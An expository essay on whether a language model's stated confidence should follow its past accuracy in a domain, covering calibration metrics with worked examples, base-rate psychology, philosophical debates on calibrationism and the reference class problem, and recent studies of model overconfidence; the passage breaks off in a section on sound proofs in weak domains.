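# Should a language model's confidence in an answer reflect its past accuracy in that domain?

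## What it means for confidence to match a track record

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use such programs to look up a date, check whether two medicines are safe together, or draft a contract. Some replies are wrong, and a wrong reply usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so users need to know how likely a reply is to be right. A model's confidence is its own estimate of that likelihood. The cognitive scientists Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that when people express their confidence, a group can work out whose judgment to trust on which point. Models now give advice too, so their users also need a way to tell which answers to trust.

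A model's confidence can rest on *case signals*, which are features of the single question and answer that hint at correctness, such as how the question looks or how firmly one answer stands out from the alternatives. It can also rest on the model's *track record*, which is the count of its past right and wrong answers in a domain. A *domain* is a kind of question, such as drug dosing or European history, for which somebody can count those answers separately. The model's *domain accuracy* is the share of its answers in the domain that were right, and its *domain error rate* is the share that were wrong.

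How certain an answer appears and how accurate the model has been on similar questions often support the same level of confidence. We have to choose between them when they conflict, such as when an answer about two medicines appears completely certain but the model has answered half of such questions incorrectly.

### Where the record comes from

By default, a deployed language model does not grow more careful with a type of question after getting it wrong, as a pharmacist does after learning that she misjudged three drug interactions in a month. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, normally stay fixed while people use it, so its answer to one user does not affect its answer to another.

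Some products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model. But a note that a user once asked about blood thinners doesn't record whether the answer was right. Such notes mostly help the model infer what users want. The latest revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, treats conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

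Often nobody has graded a model's answers. A track record requires someone to check the answers, sort the questions into domains and keep a tally for that particular model. If a user gets a wrong date for a battle and never finds out, the error isn't recorded.

Once the tally exists, it has three routes into the model's confidence:

- Developers can grade a large set of answers and train the model on the results, so that the weights come to carry some trace of where the model does well.
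- Someone can write the figures into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers: "your answers on drug interactions have been right 50% of the time."
- Software outside the model can hold the tally and change the number afterwards, for instance by recalibration, which corrects raw confidence with a curve fitted to past answers whose correctness is known.

It matters which model a track record belongs to, because models are replaced quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Its target date for retirement from ordinary chat is 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices. A record begun on the first day would cover less than six months of use, and the successor would start with no record or one borrowed from another model.

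### How to read confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a number for a model's confidence is to ask the model. *Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that the model reports in words or figures, such as "I'm not sure" or "I'm 70% sure". The model generates this report by the same process as the answer, and nothing in that process forces the figure to equal how often such answers are right.

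Researchers can infer a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking it to state a number. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. A free-form answer has no single letter to use, so researchers add a step, which Steyvers and Peters describe as p(true). After the model writes its answer, the researcher asks it whether the answer is true or false and takes the probability of "true" as the confidence.

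One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. The answers can differ because most models can pick their tokens by a weighted random draw. If 18 out of 20 answers give the same year for a treaty, agreement is 90%. If the answers are scattered over six different years, the model is close to guessing. This method requires 20 answers instead of one, and it can't detect a popular error the model has learned, because the model will repeat that error on every run.

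These readings can differ for the same answer. In the research that Steyvers and Peters review, token probabilities tracked correctness from question to question more closely than stated confidence did, which suggests that a model's computation contains information about likely errors that is missing from its stated confidence. "The model's confidence" in a study may therefore refer to any of three numbers, and results for one may not apply to the others.

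A probability of 0.95 on a letter is the share of probability the model gives that letter among the possible next tokens. Like the other two measures, it is not a count of past answers. Only checking answers can show whether those given at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, on drug questions or anywhere else.

### How to score it

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. If it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98%, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all the answers given 98% are wrong.

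The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Steyvers and Peters warn that skill at the task itself also affects AUROC, so the score may rise because a model gives better answers, even if it is no better at telling which ones are right. This complicates comparisons between a domain where a model does well and one where it does badly.

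*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration. The analyst sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A score of zero is best. The bins usually mix answers from every domain, so ECE can be low even when the model is poorly calibrated in a particular domain.

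The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. Giving every answer 50% confidence always gives a score of 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for confidence that carries no information.

Steyvers and Peters plot results for two older OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with token probabilities as the measure of confidence. Its AUROC was 0.778 and its ECE was 0.115, and it tended to be overconfident. GPT-4.1 mini, after extra training to state its confidence, answered short trivia questions and reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.07. The model, the task and the measure of confidence all differ, so we can't tell which difference explains the better scores.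 The figures are also pooled across subjects. MMLU covers dozens of them, and an average gap of 11.5 points could include near-perfect calibration in one subject and a gap of 30 points in another.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 history questions right and 50 of 100 questions about drug interactions right. It states 70% confidence in every answer.

Over the whole set it is right 140 times in 200, which is 70%. Calibration is perfect and ECE is zero. In history, however, its confidence is 20 points too low, and on drug interactions it is 20 points too high. The two errors cancel in the average. They don't cancel for a nurse who only ever asks about drugs, and who meets a string of 70% answers that hold up half the time. (Researchers use the word multicalibration for the stricter demand that calibration hold inside each of many overlapping groups of questions as well as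 on average.)

The Brier score picks up some of the trouble. A right answer at 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and a wrong one costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49:

- 140 right answers: 140 × 0.09 = 12.6
- 60 wrong answers: 60 × 0.49 = 29.4
- Brier score: (12.6 + 29.4) / 200 = 0.21

Now let the model state its domain accuracy instead, 90% on every history question and 50% on every drug question:

- History: 90 × (0.9 − 1)² + 10 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.9 + 8.1 = 9
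- Drug interactions: 100 × 0.5² = 25
- Brier score: (9 + 25) / 200 = 0.17

The nurse is better off, but every drug answer still carries the same flat 50%, so she can't tell which ones to double-check. Suppose that half of the drug questions look familiar, because they concern common medicines and the model gives the same answer on every run, and that 40 of those 50 answers are right. The other 50 look unfamiliar, and only 10 of the answers are right. If the model uses this signal too, it gives 80% to the familiar-looking ones and 20% to the rest:

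- History, as before: 9
- Familiar drug questions: 40 × (0.8 − 1)² + 10 × (0.8 − 0)² = 1.6 + 6.4 = 8
- Unfamiliar drug questions: 10 × (0.2 − 1)² + 40 × (0.2 − 0)² = 6.4 + 1.6 = 8
- Brier score: (9 + 8 + 8) / 200 = 0.125

| Confidence the model gives | ECE, all 200 answers | Gap within each domain | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% everywhere | 0 | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Domain accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
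| Domain accuracy and familiarity | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.125 |

AUROC is calculated by comparing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs, and counting ties as half a win. With domain accuracy as the confidence, the right answer ranks higher in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs and ties in 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400, so AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. Adding familiarity gives 6,100 wins and 1,700 ties, which raises AUROC to 0.83. Domain accuracy helps only when the two answers come from different domains. Among the drug questions alone, every answer gets the same 50% confidence, so AUROC is 0.5, and adding familiarity raises it to 0.8.

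Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in every row of the table, so an analyst who looked only at that number couldn't tell a model that misleads the nurse from one that warns her about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

Suppose a group of answers has accuracy p and every answer is given confidence c. The average Brier score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which rearranges to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misstating the group's accuracy. It is zero when c equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by stating a confidence above or below p. The second term depends only on how mixed the group is between right and wrong answers, so no choice of c can reduce it. In the example, stating the domain accuracy removes a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 in both domains, which accounts for the full drop from 0.21 to 0.17. Using familiarity as well reduces the second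 term, which domain accuracy alone can't do. It splits a group where that term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 into two less mixed groups where it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. That reduction of 0.09 applies to half the questions, so the average score drops by a further 0.045.

The example is simpler than real use because the same 200 answers both set the confidence and score it. A real record comes from earlier questions, so it carries sampling error. If 50 of 100 earlier answers were right, the true accuracy could easily lie anywhere from 40% to 60%. The case signal also depends on a record of sorts, since somebody had to count how often familiar-looking drug answers were right before the look of a question could be turned into a figure such as 80% or 20%.

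### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask, in their published behaviour documents, for confidence that fits the evidence. According to Newsroom America, the value of honesty in OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In August, OpenAI had already added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", where differences between domains would fit naturally. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic also uses in training, includes being calibrated in its account of honesty. The essay *Model Integrity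 and Character* quotes this as having "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". These general statements don't mention reliability that varies by domain, and they leave open whether a count of past answers is part of the evidence. This matters because the model that gives 70% everywhere is calibrated on average, and only its record by domain shows what is wrong with it. Askell and colleagues do list models' limited knowledge of themselves as a source of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour, and a model's ignorance of its own error rates seems a fair example.

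### Four views

On one view, the record alone sets the model's confidence, so it gives about 50% to any answer on drug interactions, however certain that answer looks. On the opposite view, confidence depends only on signals from the question at hand. On a third view, the model starts from the record and adjusts for those signals, as familiarity shifted 50% to 80% or 20% in the example. Others would apply the record outside the model, using software that tracks past accuracy to correct the model's confidence or withhold an answer if the corrected figure is too low. This last proposal is about where the correction happens, so it is compatible with any of the other views on how much the record should weigh.

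## The case for letting the track record lead

A model that bases its confidence only on its track record ignores any evidence in the question itself. Defenders of this view accept that drawback because they think reasoners most often go wrong by relying on how a single case looks. They can cite half a century of experiments on how people make predictions.

### How people neglect the record

A *base rate* is the share of cases of some kind that turn out a certain way. A model's accuracy in a domain is the base rate of right answers there. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested how people use base rates. They told participants that psychologists had written short sketches of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 70 of the men were engineers, and the other heard that 30 were. Participants then read several sketches and gave the probability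 that each man was an engineer. The two groups' average estimates were only about five points apart, though they should have been very different. Kahneman and Tversky had written one sketch, of a man called Dick, to give no hint of his profession. Both groups put his chance of being an engineer at 50%, when the right figures were 70% and 30%. People who had no sketch used the base rate correctly, so even an uninformative sketch was enough to make people ignore the base rate.

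Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered an explanation in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the strength of evidence, or how striking it is, from its weight, or how much of it there is or how far it deserves trust. Suppose a spun coin lands on one side three times in five, and you have to work out which side it favours. Each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen spins also give 77%, because heads again lead by three. Participants were much more confident after seeing three heads in three spins than after seeing ten in seventeen.

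Griffin and Tversky also had people compare pairs of American states. Participants did about as well as chance when judging which state had more high-school graduates and which had higher voter turnout, but they felt surer about education, where they had more of an impression to go on. (The same habit may help explain the hard-easy effect, people's overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.) A language model that puts 95% on one answer choice in a domain where it is usually wrong is in a similar position, because its signal is strong but has little weight behind it.

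Kahneman and Dan Lovallo recommend a remedy, the *outside view*, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the outside view forecasts a project by asking how similar projects turned out, instead of working from its plan and the obstacles they can foresee, which is the inside view. Their example is a team that Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school curriculum on decision making. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had fared. The expert had made the same sort of guess as his colleagues without consulting what he knew about those teams, but he now recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team finished eight years later.

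These studies show that people give the record too little weight, but not that they should rely on it alone. Kahneman and Tversky judged their participants by Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the evidence about the case, so a sketch that sounded like an engineer should have raised the estimated probability that the person was one. Kahneman and Lovallo's advice is more radical because forecasters who return to the details of a case tend to let them dominate the estimate. Their advice also requires deciding which past cases count as similar, which is known as the reference class problem.

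### Calibrationism

Some philosophers defend a stricter rule, *calibrationism*, which tells a reasoner who learns how reliable it is to adopt that figure as its confidence.

The standard case, which Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, takes from Adam Elga, concerns a pilot on her way to Hawaii. She works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude she risks hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do such sums up there get them right only 50% of the time. Her sums are in fact correct, but she has no way to tell. Many people feel that she should now be 50% confident of reaching Hawaii, and that if ground control had said 60%, she should be 60% confident. Applied to a track record, the argument runs:

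1. Confidence in a conclusion should equal one's expected reliability on the question, which is the probability that one's judgment about it is correct.
2. One must estimate that reliability without relying on the reasoning that produced the conclusion.
3. With that reasoning set aside, the best guide to reliability is how often one has been right on such questions in such conditions.
4. So confidence in the conclusion should equal the success rate in the record.

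The usual support for premise 1 is a comparison with instruments. If a thermometer reads 53 degrees, and all you have to go on is that it is right half the time, you should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether we should treat our own faculties the same way, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He explores the idea without quite endorsing it. One consequence that troubles him is that nobody could then reasonably trust their own convictions over another person's without some prior reason to think themselves the better judge.

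Premise 2 is meant to block the excuse that this must be one of the times the reasoner got it right. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who agrees that she is only 50% reliable at this altitude, but says that her calculations show enough fuel, so this must be one of those times. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, gives a similar example. Alison deduces a conclusion from two premises, and her friend Ben, who has an excellent record in this kind of logic, thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Alison could run through her proof again and conclude that Ben is wrong this time. But Ben's disagreement puts that proof in doubt, so she can't use it to dismiss him.

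Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence* shows what happens when somebody repeatedly reasons like the cocky pilot. Anton, an anaesthetist, has good reason to believe that a prankster has drugged him and that doctors in his state pick the right dose 60% of the time. Suppose he still stays highly confident in each dose he works out. After many patients, he can count every dose as correct and conclude that his record is superb and the drug can't have affected him, even though he has never checked a dose against anything but his own judgment. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A language model that built its track record by grading its own answers would be doing the same thing, so somebody else has to grade them.

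Premise 3 extends the argument from drugged doctors to track records, which requires some care. White treats reliability as a propensity, something like an objective chance of getting the answer right. A good thermometer can have a run of bad luck, so past results are only evidence about reliability. Christensen adds that reliability is not a single number, since a thermometer may read too high in direct sunlight and a person may be overconfident only when hungry. He would have a reasoner ask how confident someone should be after arriving at this particular degree of belief, given everything known about their habits. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives a related probability rule for revising a belief based on one's reliability on similar claims. On both accounts, the initial level of confidence matters as well as the domain, so the relevant track record is more like a calibration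 curve than a single success rate.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, notes an objection from Isaacs that the rule, calibrationism, itself ignores a base rate, which is awkward for anyone who began with Kahneman and Tversky. Suppose that a model sorts pairs of medicines into dangerous and safe and is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and that 10 pairs in 1,000 are dangerous. It will correctly flag 9 of the 10 dangerous pairs and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of its 108 warnings, about 8%, are right. Although the model is 90% reliable, 90% confidence in one of its warnings would be far too high. Bradley replies that the problem disappears in some cases, such as when both answers start out equally likely. For a language model, the natural repair is to count the record separately for each answer it gives, which amounts to choosing a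 narrower set of past cases.

### Schoenfield's dilemma

If your expected reliability is 60%, the rule leaves open what you should be 60% confident in. Schoenfield's objection starts from this question.

Under what Bradley calls judgment-calibrationism, you should be 60% confident in whatever you concluded. Under evidence-calibrationism, you should be 60% confident in whatever your original evidence actually supports. The two views agree as long as you reasoned well. But suppose the pilot misread her figures and the instruments really show too little fuel. Under judgment-calibrationism she should be 60% confident that she will make it, and under evidence-calibrationism she should be 60% confident that she won't.

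Schoenfield argues that judgment-calibrationism makes it too easy to be rational, because any blunder counts as a rational belief if the person who makes it is usually good at that kind of reasoning. In her example, she has an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins. If she sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that tails is due, then under this rule she should be highly confident that the next flip will be tails, and her confidence is rational.

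Applying the rule only when people have positive evidence that they are reliable doesn't help, because they nearly always have plenty. Nor does it help much to say that matching the record is necessary but not sufficient for a rational belief, because someone who has misjudged the evidence may then have no rational option. Schoenfield describes someone who sees a forecast of rain, wrongly concludes that it will be sunny, and hears from an infallible oracle that the forecast points to rain and that her weather judgments are reliably the opposite of the truth. Everything she knows now favours rain, so a theory on which no belief about tomorrow's weather is rational for her is wrong.

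Evidence-calibrationism avoids these problems but loses the analogy with the thermometer. When a thermometer is 50% reliable, people give 50% confidence to its reading, not to whatever the true temperature is. Similarly, the 60% figure measures how often the pilot's judgments are right, and Schoenfield sees no reason to attach it to a proposition the pilot didn't judge to be true. The rule is also hard to follow. To give 60% confidence to what the evidence really supports, the pilot has to work out what it supports, which is the ability hypoxia is supposed to have damaged.

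Sliwa and Horowitz defend evidence-calibrationism anyway. They imagine that Anton's colleague Anna reads the same chart, wrongly picks the other dose and hears the same story about the drug. They think it matters that Anton was right about the evidence and Anna wasn't, and that only evidence-calibrationism captures this difference. They admit that their rule considers which way the evidence points but not how strongly, so Anton ends up 60% confident whether the chart supports his dose at 70% or at 99%. They reply that even very strong support doesn't protect against bad reasoning, since a long proof supports its conclusion completely but is just as open to doubt when the mathematician may be drugged.

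Schoenfield's own solution is to treat judgment-calibrationism as a principle of reasoning, a guide for moving from one thought to the next. Used this way, it doesn't imply that the resulting belief fits the evidence. Bradley thinks each rule is true for a different sense of "ought". Judgment-calibrationism is about how to proceed from your current beliefs, and evidence-calibrationism is about what your total evidence supports. Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, raises a more basic puzzle. News that someone has drugged a detective doesn't weaken the link between the fingerprints and the suspect, so it is hard to see why the news should weaken the detective's belief. Yet it also seems incoherent to hold a belief while regarding the process behind it as no more reliable than a coin toss. Ye defends a revised calibrationism intended to avoid the difficulties of the traditional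 version.

The dilemma is somewhat weaker for language models. Developers can build a system that gives 60% to the answer it produced, but not one that gives 60% to the answer the evidence really supports, because a system that could identify that answer would simply give it. If they treat this as a rule for reporting confidence, in the spirit of Schoenfield's solution, they don't need to worry about whether it makes the model rational. But her coin example still has a practical counterpart, since a model with a good record would give the same high confidence to an absurd answer as to a careful one.

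### When the judge is the system that made the error

A pilot can check with ground control, but a language model that rates its own answer uses, by default, the same weights that produced it, so whatever caused a mistake can also hide it. A false belief picked up in training will make a wrong answer look right when the model checks it, just as it did when the model produced it. Models also seem to have no special insight that makes up for this, since they predict their own correctness no better than other models do. If so, premise 2 requires something a model can hardly supply on its own, which makes a record kept by somebody else more valuable.

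Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model judges an answer differently when it appears to be the model's own. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and six models with downloadable weights, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They placed each of a question's four options either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as though the model had said it, or in the user's part, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. They measured confidence as p(true), as a percentage, and as a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

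Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average gap for phrases was 26.8 percentage points, which they report as up to 26%. They found the same tendency in a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| How the model reported confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six models | Extra ECE, six models | Extra confidence in "own" answer, GPT-5.2 |
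|---|---|---|---|
| p(true) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrases | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 22.2 points |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With phrases, the gap was 46 points for the larger Qwen model and 2.5 points for the larger Llama. The bias also appeared, usually in a milder form, on school mathematics problems, questions built around common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

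Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Presenting the options as the user's lowered the totals to between 135% and 243%, so much of the overconfidence remained.

The experiment is a little less direct than the paper's title suggests. The researchers inserted every answer option, including three wrong ones for each right one, so the models hadn't chosen most of the answers that counted as their own. With so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration, whether or not it helps the model tell right from wrong. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly, for instance between "your answer" and "the answer", so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. Sanz-Guerrero and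 colleagues didn't show the models a track record, and their proposed remedy, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, doesn't need one. The study does support premise 2, since it found that a model's assessment of an answer depends partly on whose answer it seems to be, which has nothing to do with whether it is right.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, studied a different weakness, the model's sense of how hard a problem is. He wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verifiable answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. He tested 38 models on both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, and asked every question five times, which gave 45,402 graded answers. The models got 58.7% of the original problems right. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by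 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. He then sorted the results by the rating that each model had given the original version:

- Among the problems rated easiest, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.0%, a loss of 17.6 points.
- Among those rated hardest, it fell from 38.1% to 32.0%, a loss of 6.1 points.

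The models' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy even without the extra passage. The correlation was only −0.185, and the models did no better on the quarter of problems they rated easiest than on the next quarter. With the passage added, they rated the problems slightly easier rather than harder, by 0.18 of a point, though that difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.071).

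Other signals in the answers gave no warning. The models gave explanations about as often as before, their conclusions still followed from their stated reasoning about 85% of the time, and on average their answers were about as consistent when a question was repeated. Models without a separate reasoning mode became slightly more consistent while getting more answers wrong, which could mislead a user who relies on agreement between repeated answers.

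Akimitsu measured less about confidence than the title suggests. A difficulty rating given before attempting a problem is not the same as confidence in a finished answer, and a model might become less sure after working through the sums. Part of the contrast between easy and hard problems also arises because a model can't lose accuracy it never had. The model never succeeded on the original problem in 42.3% of the model-and-problem pairs rated hardest, against 14.2% of those rated easiest. When Akimitsu left out the pairs with no original success, the link between rated difficulty and damage weakened and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. All the problems also come from one field.

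He didn't give the models their past results, so the experiment can't show that a track record would have helped. It does show a risk of relying on one. The models were right on about 59% of the original problems but only about 46% of the altered ones. A record built on the original problems would have lowered a model's confidence if it was certain of an easy-looking problem, but the record would still have been 12 points too high, because the new questions differed from the old ones in a way that nobody had tracked.

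## The case for judging each answer on its own

If a record overstates accuracy by 12 points, developers can correct it by checking newer answers. But people who would judge each answer on its own object that even an exact accuracy figure for a domain gives every answer in it the same confidence, so it can't help a user choose between two of them.

### What an exact record leaves out

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the Brier score into three parts, which puts a number on this complaint. Sort the answers into groups, so that all the answers in a group have the same confidence c. Let p be the share of a group's answers that were right, and q the share of all answers that were right. Then:

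- *Reliability* is the average of (c − p)² over all answers. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low figure is good.
- *Resolution* is the average of (p − q)². It is high when the confidence levels separate answers into groups with very different accuracies.
- *Uncertainty* is q(1 − q), which depends only on how many answers were right.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Here are the 100 drug questions from the earlier example, half of which the model got right, with three ways of assigning confidence:

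| Confidence on drug questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all of them | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% if familiar, 20% if not | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 99% if familiar, 60% if not | 0.098 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.258 |

A model that states its accuracy in a domain as its confidence in every answer there has perfect reliability but zero resolution within that domain. Its resolution across the history and drug questions together is 0.04, because it states a different confidence in each domain.

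Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One ignores the weather and always announces 50%. The other has a crystal ball, announces 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. To tell them apart, Dawid checks calibration on subsets of days. If it rains every second day, the first forecaster is miscalibrated on the odd days. His strictest test allows any subset that a checker could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts converge in the long run. A model that gives 50% confidence on every drug question fails the test once anyone can tell the familiar questions from the unfamiliar ones. Dawid advises using the more detailed information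 whenever we have it.

Those who think confidence should reflect past accuracy can point to the bottom row of the table. That model separates its good answers from its bad ones exactly as well as the model above it, but its overconfidence hurts it slightly more than the separation helps, so it does worse than the flat 50%. Their opponents correctly reply that relabelling 99% as 80% and 60% as 20% would repair the bottom row, while no relabelling of a flat 50% would reveal which answers were wrong. However, the relabelling relies on a count of past answers.

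Dawid himself has some sympathy for coarse figures. He notes that no forecasting procedure is guaranteed to pass his strictest test, and that using detailed personal information turns forecasting into clinical judgment, which practitioners often trust far more than their results justify. A forecaster who deliberately uses only a few simple characteristics loses what Dawid calls incisiveness but gains robustness. He thinks a court might reasonably accept that trade when assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend.

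### Which record?

Suppose a user asks in Portuguese whether an 80-year-old can take ibuprofen with warfarin. The model has answered 50% of drug-interaction questions correctly, 85% of medical questions, 70% of questions in Portuguese, and 90% of yes-or-no questions about common medicines. Even if all four figures are exact, we can't tell from them which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

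Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises for most of the rival definitions, and that the ones that escape it do so by giving little guidance about what to expect. He thinks part of the problem goes away once we accept that a probability is always relative to some description of the case. We still have to decide which description to act on.

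Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his own failure rate across all exams, or from the failure rate of all students on this exam. Both estimates are defensible, but they will usually differ, and each leaves out something that the other includes. Similarly, we could estimate the chance that a language model's answer to a drug question is right from how often it gets drug questions right, or from how often models in general get this particular question right. Dawid says that Karl's "true" risk ought to draw on everything known about students and exams together, but that it is far from obvious how to do this.

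Doctors face this problem when they estimate a patient's risk. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid prediction methods can give very different estimates for the same patient because they use different risk factors. Each method may be accurate for the groups it defines.

Using the narrowest group available may not give us a usable figure. Dawid gives the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. We can match him with people of the same age and sex, then with those who also smoke as he does, then with those who also eat and exercise as he does. The figure is not guaranteed to settle as we add details, and the group shrinks until it contains only Sam. Similarly, as we define a kind of question more narrowly, we run out of past answers to count.

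In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) offer defenders of the record a partial answer. They argue that the problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as a developer whose model answers millions of questions. Roughly, if two tallies give 80% and 50% for the same thousand answers, checking those answers will show that at least one tally is off by 15 points or more on average, whatever the true share is. Correcting that tally lowers its Brier score on those answers by at least 0.15² = 0.0225. The score can't fall below zero, so after enough corrections the tallies can't differ widely on many questions. Roth and Tolbert accept that this doesn't settle the probability for an individual case. The method also needs enough checked answers where the tallies disagree, and nobody will have those for rare kinds of question.

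The same dispute has run for years on the forum LessWrong, as a debate over inside and outside views. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must return after death, as waking returns after sleep. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a manager who insists that his software project is unlike all the late ones. Phaecrinon replies that past cases are a good guide when the same sort of process produced them. One year's Christmas shopping is a guide to the next year's, but not to when a textbook will be finished. He also asks why life should be compared with sleep rather than with a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself. If two people each find their own comparison self-evident, they cannot settle the matter, whereas people who argue about the underlying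 mechanism can at least test their claims.

Yudkowsky's Plato makes two good points. A poor comparison may still be the best one we have, and we trust engineers' detailed calculations because engineers have been right many times before. The second point applies well to language models. We should rely on how an answer looks to the extent that similar-looking answers have turned out to be right, which again requires counting past successes.

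In an earlier mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky says that a real outside view is a record you can look up of what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people now also use the term for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting whatever sounds strange, among other things. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the term gives the other methods a respectability that only reference classes have earned. One reviewer replied that the broad distinction is useful and that misuse is a poor reason to drop a word. Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes themselves. By his standard, a thousand graded answers on drug interactions count as a reference class, but a general feeling that "models are bad at medicine" doesn't.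 So the argument about rival classes is strongest where questions are new or mixed, and fairly weak where a model repeatedly answers the same narrow sort of question.

### A sound proof in a weak domain

Suppose a model is right about number theory only half the time, and it writes a ten-line proof in which every step follows. A strict calibrationist would say the model should be 50% confident in the conclusion. That seems odd, because the model's errors on other problems don't make any step of this proof invalid. Philosophers who hold the *right reasons* view think that someone who has reasoned correctly from the evidence should believe the conclusion, even when there is reason to doubt their ability.

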